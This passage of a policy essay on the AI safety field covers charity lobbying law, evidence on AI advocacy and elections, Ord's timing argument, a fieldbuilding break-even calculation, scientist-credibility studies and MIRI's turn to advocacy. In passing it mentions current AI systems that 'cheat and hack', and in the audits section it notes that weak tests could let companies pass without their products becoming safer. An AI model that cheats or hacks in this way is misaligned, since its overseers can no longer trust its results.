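"Grass roots" lobbying, which tries to influence legislation through public opinion, has a smaller limit. The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* sets it at a quarter of the total allowance, or $62,500 in this example. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it exceeds both. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, including $100,000 on grass roots lobbying, it would be $50,000 over the total limit and $37,500 over the grass roots limit. It would owe 25% of $50,000, or $12,500. A charity that keeps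 overspending across four years can lose its tax exemption.

In law, lobbying is a much narrower category than advocacy. A message to a legislator counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public also has to encourage people to act, for instance by giving them a legislator's phone number. The table applies the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* to a hypothetical charity that supports the Frontier Act.

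| What the charity does | Does it legally count as lobbying? | Is it advocacy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes a neutral study of how audits work in finance | No | No |
| Writes to members of Congress asking them to vote for the Act | Yes, direct | Yes |
| Praises the Act in its newsletter without asking readers to do anything | No | Yes |
| Adds "call your representative" and a phone number | Yes, grass roots | Yes |
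| Answers a written request from a committee for technical advice | No | Usually not |
| Proposes detailed rules to the Commerce Department after the Act passes | No | Yes |
| Urges OpenAI to accept an audit | No | Yes |

Several kinds of advocacy therefore don't count towards the allowance, including protests that ask a company to change its behaviour. Some practical research doesn't count either. In one example from the regulations, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring, which professionals use, and later lobbies states to make it law, but only the cost of the lobbying counts. An institute that developed a standard way to test AI models could probably rely on the same reasoning.

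But a charity can't avoid the limits just by calling something a report. Suppose it sends 50 people a report that supports a bill, and two months later sends the same report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The cost of producing the report then also counts as grass-roots lobbying, unless there is good evidence that the charity wrote it for some other purpose.

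Groups that want to do more lobbying often set up a second body, a "501(c)(4)" social welfare organisation, which the IRS allows to lobby as its main or only activity. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has its Action Fund. It makes sense to keep the charity too, because donors can generally deduct gifts to it from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4). It is safer to set up the second body early, since a charity that has lost its status by lobbying too much can't become a 501(c)(4).

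In England and Wales, the limits on political activity by charities depend on its purpose rather than on a spending formula. Charities may campaign to change laws and policies if this supports their charitable purpose, and may even put all their resources into it for a time. But political activity must not become the reason the charity exists, according to *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*. The definition of political activity is also wider than the American definition of lobbying. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* includes attempts to influence decisions by foreign governments and public bodies, so proposing rules to a government department would count.

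### Whether advocacy works

A group's election results mostly reflect which candidates it picked, so they are not a direct measure of its success. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59%), as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future (85%), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That seems to conflict with the figures above, but the two counts probably cover different sets of races.

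A win may not change policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. A better measure would compare the winners' votes on AI bills with those of similar politicians whom neither network supported, but nobody can make that comparison until Congress votes on such bills.

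Bores's defeat is also weak evidence that money decides elections. Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money "buried" him, but the AI network that backed him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. He might have lost by more without that help, or the advertisements may have done little for either side.

Polls suggest that the public agrees with much of what advocates want. According to figures Wiblin cites, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. About four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But people can agree with a position in a poll without making it a priority, and Wiblin thinks AI was at most the fourth or fifth most important issue in the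 election.

These polls also don't show that campaigns changed anyone's mind. NDTV Profit attributes the growing concern to data centre construction and AI-enabled hacks, which would have worried people without any campaign. A campaign could measure its own effect by polling the same towns before and after and comparing them with towns it left alone:

effect = (change in support where the campaign ran) − (change in support elsewhere)

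If support for audits rose from 50% to 60% in the campaign towns and from 50% to 57% elsewhere, the campaign added about 3 points. Reporting 10 points would credit the campaign with 7 points that came from the news. The comparison is fair only if support was moving the same way in both groups of towns beforehand, so it is best to choose the campaign towns at random.

Individual messages are easier to test. Researchers can randomly give some people an argument about extinction and others an argument about fraud or hacking, then ask everyone about the same bill. They should ask again some weeks later, because an effect that fades before the vote matters little. A message that persuades the public may still not persuade a senator.

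Protests are harder to test because organisers choose places where they already have supporters. The San Francisco marches also took place in the city where many of the leading companies' employees live, so persuading one engineer could matter more than persuading thousands of other people, and a crowd count would not measure that. Aleesa Carbo, a MATS fellow at the July march, thought protests alone might not be enough but could lead people to contact their representatives. Organisers could test this fairly cheaply by asking marchers and a comparison group whether they later contacted their representatives.

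### The case for more advocacy

Companies in a race have a reason to ignore expensive safety methods. Advocates can change that by getting a method made compulsory for every company at once. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" showed a similar concern when they asked for tools that could slow all the leading companies, not just their own employers.

Wiblin argues that government policy on AI is far out of line with what voters want. If he is right, advocates need to turn existing opinion into votes rather than change the public's mind, which is slow and expensive. They also have an unusual opportunity in the new Congress, where AI is more prominent than before and several members have sponsored state AI laws.

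Opponents of regulation have an easier job than supporters, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Equal spending would therefore favour opponents. This gives supporters a good reason to spend more, but also a reason to choose modest bills that fewer people want to stop.

The evidence is mixed on whether advocacy is short of money. McAleese counted far fewer advocates than researchers, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave little of its money to clear cases of advocacy in 2025. But Public First says it spent more on one election than the fund gave to all its causes that year. Money may be short for long-term work, such as helping legislators' staff write a bill, rather than for advertising.

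### Objections

There isn't much sign yet that voters are splitting along party lines over AI safety, though some people worry that more advocacy will make it a partisan issue. The Frontier Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and a bill requiring "kill switches" all have sponsors from both parties. The House Republican leadership opposes rushing into regulation, while Republican senators such as Josh Hawley have pushed for action. Democrats are also divided, because some want a ban on superintelligence and others want safety reviews.

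The worry is still reasonable after an election in which many Democrats campaigned against technology companies. The walkout's partners came largely from progressive causes, and a Republican who might support audits may not want to be associated with them. Advocates can reduce the risk by funding candidates in both parties, as Public First does, and by running separate campaigns for different audiences. But they can't control who else takes up the issue, and turning down every partisan ally would make their movement much smaller.

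Another objection is that advocates are asking for too much too early. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, says emergency regulation would make America lose the AI race to China. Even someone who disagrees with him might think a ban on superintelligence is premature. According to its summary, Sanders and Casar's proposal covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", and a court would find it hard to decide when a model does that. A badly written law could also use up the political support needed for a better one.

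Advocates can reply that laws take years and AI systems now change within months, so waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. This reply works best for measures that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be smaller than people fear, such as building ways to verify a slowdown, requiring companies to report incidents and licensing auditors. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban is easier to defend than Sanders and Casar's because it includes conditions for lifting it.

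The last worry is that companies will use safety arguments to get rules that suit them. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements, but its president helped fund a network that fights strict regulation. Anthropic's support for Public First could be sincere and still help the company, if the rules cost its competitors more. Trump made the opposite complaint in September. To cast doubt on the warnings, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but companies often ask for regulation they expect to survive.

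It makes more sense to judge a bill by its text than by whether a company supports it. If every rule that a company supported were rejected, companies could block good rules by endorsing them. Requirements that grow with a company's revenue, as in the Frontier Act, are less likely to shut out small competitors than a flat fee. The timing of support also matters, because a company takes some risk by backing a bill while legislators are still debating it, but almost none by backing it on the day it is signed.

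## How the activities depend on and compete with each other

People who could do safety research could often recruit researchers or campaign instead, so the three activities compete for the same people. The best choice depends partly on how much time is left before AI becomes very powerful.

### Early growth and late research

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why some work is more valuable when done early and some when done late. The reason to wait is that people can't see distant threats clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years on one approach to safe AI and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as it would be if done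 later.

He gives four reasons to do some work early:

- **Course setting.** The sooner people find out that they are heading in the wrong direction, the less work they waste.
- **Self-improvement.** A new skill or a better-run organisation pays off for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that each depend on the one before, so adding more people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was least sure about this one.

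Ord concluded that the field should concentrate on the first three for about a decade and do more direct research after that. He allowed for some early research, because it could show whether a risk was credible and win academic respect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published two years later, seems to have won the field some of that respect. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly could lose sight of its values or collapse.

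The Center for AI Safety's model of student programmes used a 20% annual discount rate for direct research, which is almost the opposite of Ord's view. Ord's view was probably closer to the truth in 2014, when nobody could experiment on anything like today's models. His argument for waiting is much weaker now that researchers can study systems that already cheat and hack.

### A break-even calculation

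Ord gives no formula, but some simple arithmetic shows how much the deadline matters. The inputs are only illustrative. Suppose T years remain until safety research stops being useful. A researcher who works the whole time contributes T years. A fieldbuilder causes r extra people a year to become researchers, and each needs L years to train and find a job. Someone recruited at time t then contributes T − L − t years, so the total is:

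research years from fieldbuilding = r × ∫₀^(T−L) (T − L − t) dt = r × (T − L)² / 2

The two choices are equally good when r = 2T / (T − L)². The table assumes that L is 1.5 years.

| Years left (T) | Extra researchers a year needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 |

With two years left, only people recruited in the first six months arrive in time, and they work for three months on average. With ten years left, a fieldbuilder who adds one researcher every three years does slightly better than a researcher.

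80,000 Hours' illustrative estimate for BlueDot was 14 extra careers per employee. If those took about three years to produce, the rate is nearly 5 a year, and fieldbuilding would be the better choice whenever more than two and a half years remained. If the courses made the difference for 1% of graduates instead of the assumed 10%, fieldbuilding would be the better choice only if at least about seven years remained.

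The same person can also do both, recruiting first and then switching to research, as Ord recommended. Another month of recruiting is worth more than a month of research as long as the time left is greater than L + 1/r. If r is 1, the person should switch two and a half years before the deadline. With five years left at the start, this produces 8.1 research years, compared with 6.1 from recruiting throughout and 5 from research throughout.

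The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Quality.** If recruits do half as much useful research as the person who recruited them, the break-even rate doubles.
- **Management.** If each recruit also takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, the rate for T = 5 rises from 0.8 to 2.
- **Value of late work.** If research becomes more valuable near the deadline, as Ord expected, fieldbuilding looks better, because recruits do most of their work then.
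- **Automation.** If AI agents take over much of the research, recruits may arrive when there is less for them to do.

Nobody knows T either. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He therefore thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect, but he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

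The arithmetic supports Ord, because the payoff from fieldbuilding grows with the square of the time available. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away. Someone who plans for the six-year average would need to add 0.6 researchers a year to break even. Averaging the results of the two cases reduces this to 0.33, since almost all of the gain comes from the longer one. But he also expects AI safety to be less neglected in future, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

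### Whether campaigning costs researchers their credibility

Advocacy could damage research if people stop trusting scientists who campaign. John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this with climate science in 2014 and published the results in 2017. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Over 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional scientist and one of his Facebook posts. According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the posts covered six degrees of advocacy, from reporting the level of carbon dioxide to recommending limits on coal power plants.

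Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and trust in scientists generally didn't noticeably change. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The experiment was a mild test, though. People read one post, which they could easily have ignored in real life, and no post was openly partisan.

A follow-up study, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), suggests that people react more to the policy than to the advocacy itself. In the study, 2,453 Americans read an extract from a scientist's opinion article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions contained only facts, and others added a mild or a controversial proposal. Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. On climate change, a mild proposal raised credibility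 by 0.29 points, and a controversial one made almost no difference. On severe weather, both kinds of proposal raised it. The scale had a labelling error, so these figures are slightly uncertain.

Results from later experiments on protest disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that led to arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it. Joining didn't lower the scientist's credibility, but it didn't increase support for the protesters or reduce support for drilling either.

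Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* that this experiment didn't include a scientist who stayed out of the protest. They included one in each of their two studies.

| Activist scientist compared with | Measure | Activist | Non-activist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attends rallies; the other speaks to the media as a neutral expert | Competence (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.65 |
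| Arrested while blocking trains; the other teaches and does research | Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| The same | Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

Going to rallies therefore harmed the scientist's standing very little, while getting arrested harmed it much more and slightly reduced trust in other scientists in the field. The effects were generally larger among people with little trust in science. The study design may explain part of the disagreement with Dablander and colleagues. Each person in Thürmer and colleagues' studies rated both scientists, which makes the contrast more obvious than it is to someone who reads about only one.

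Openly partisan advocacy seems riskier. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden for president slightly reduced trust in American scientists in general among Donald Trump's supporters and didn't significantly increase it among Biden's.

None of these experiments featured an AI researcher. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI is related to their general trust in science, but it didn't test how people react to AI researchers who campaign. The climate results probably carry over best to moderate proposals. Polls show wide support for AI safety rules, so a researcher who recommends audits in a newspaper seems unlikely to lose much trust. A researcher who blocks the entrance to a data centre might lose more, and could also affect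 how people see colleagues who didn't take part.

AI also differs from climate science in ways that could push the result in either direction. Climate scientists largely agree that the planet is warming, while AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so an AI researcher's warning may sound more like a personal opinion. Many AI researchers also have a financial interest in the companies they want regulated. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people place more trust in speakers who appear to act against their own interests. This may help a researcher who resigns from a company in protest and hurt an executive who asks for rules that competitors would struggle to meet.

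The experiments also measured only public opinion. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing colleagues' respect. The fear of losing colleagues' respect may matter more in AI safety, where some academics already think the field makes confident claims about things it barely understands.

### An institute that changed its priorities

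The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades trying to work out how to build very intelligent AI without causing a catastrophe. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a new top priority, "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

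MIRI said in its strategy announcement that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and others more willing to discuss extinction. It set three objectives: an international halt, candid communication with a wide audience, and a smaller research portfolio.

MIRI's shift from research towards advocacy was gradual. It began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance research and raising awareness in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). In a forum reply in late 2024, a member of its communications team said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". It had also created a technical governance team.

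*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* simplifies this a lot. It lists MIRI twice, as a 10-FTE technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as a 5-FTE advocacy organisation that began the same year. Neither row includes the remaining alignment research, and counting the governance team as advocates overstates how many researchers the field lost.

Since then, MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI has proposed the draft treaty to limit AI development. At the end of 2024, MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but it didn't know whether donors who had supported its alignment research would also pay for policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly answered that question in 2025 by recommending about $1.6 million for MIRI, roughly a quarter of its expected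 spending that year.

Many readers of the strategy announcement approved, but several had doubts. One worried that staff recruited for technical ability might not be good at policy. Another expected MIRI to fail politically and succeed only at "dissuading people from doing technical research". Others asked why an organisation that needed to persuade governments published its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals. A defender replied that journals were too slow and that forum posts often reached decision-makers anyway. A critic answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time to publish them in journals. That seems fair, particularly because a legislator's staff can't easily tell which forum posts experts have checked.

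Rough arithmetic shows why the bet could still be a good one. If about 600 people do technical safety research, delaying the deadline by one month gives the field 50 more person-years of work. MIRI's ten researchers would need five years to do as much. Giving up their research for that long would be worthwhile if it created a one-in-60 chance of a five-year halt. If MIRI's pessimism also led ten researchers elsewhere to quit, the chance would have to be one in 30.

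Nobody knows whether MIRI's chance of success is higher or lower than that. The calculation also depends on the field using the extra time well, and MIRI thinks alignment research has been far too slow. But by MIRI's own reasoning, advocacy and research are complementary. It expects technical work to have too little time unless policy provides more, and a halt would achieve little if nobody did the research while it lasted.

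### What each activity needs from the others

| Activity | What it needs from the others | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Trained people, grants, computing power and access to models | Only AI companies can study the most capable systems |
| Fieldbuilding | Experienced mentors, grants and jobs for graduates | Fellows move from one training programme to the next |
| Grantmaking | Expert judgement and capable founders | Money goes to familiar teams or waits for a good project |
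| Platform work | Grants and active users | Researchers repeat each other's work |
| Advocacy | Sound findings, credible experts and money that can pay for lobbying | Laws require the wrong thing, or no law passes |

Mandatory audits are one example of how advocacy could get ahead of research. If Congress passed the Frontier Act next year and the most advanced companies had to hire licensed auditors soon afterwards, someone would have to train the auditors and design their tests. If the tests were poor, companies could pass without making their products safer. The auditors might also have recently worked for the companies they were auditing. Advocates could reduce these risks by asking for requirements that take effect in stages.

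But waiting to require audits until the research is ready could also be a mistake. A legal requirement gives companies a reason to pay for them, and that money can support training and research that no foundation would fund.

A more awkward conflict arises because outside researchers usually need a company's consent to study an unreleased model closely. A testing group that campaigned for a ban on the company's main product might find its access harder to renew, even if it kept the public's trust. MIRI can call for a halt more freely because its policy work doesn't depend on this kind of access. A law giving qualified testers a right of access would reduce the conflict, but advocates would first have to get it passed.

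US law also limits lobbying by charities, including MIRI, no matter how many donors like its new strategy. These limits don't apply to research or courses, so advocacy may be short of money even when funders think it is the most useful next step.

The activities probably compete most directly for experienced people. The same senior researcher may be able to mentor fellows, assess grant applications, review papers and brief legislators. If each of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 needed two hours of mentoring a week for 12 weeks, that would take 48,000 hours, or about 27 people working full time for a year. Split evenly among 600 researchers, this would take less than 5% of each person's working year, but if only 60 of them were experienced enough to mentor well, it would take almost half of each mentor's year. Persuading experienced academics to become mentors would ease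 this shortage much sooner than recruiting more fellows.
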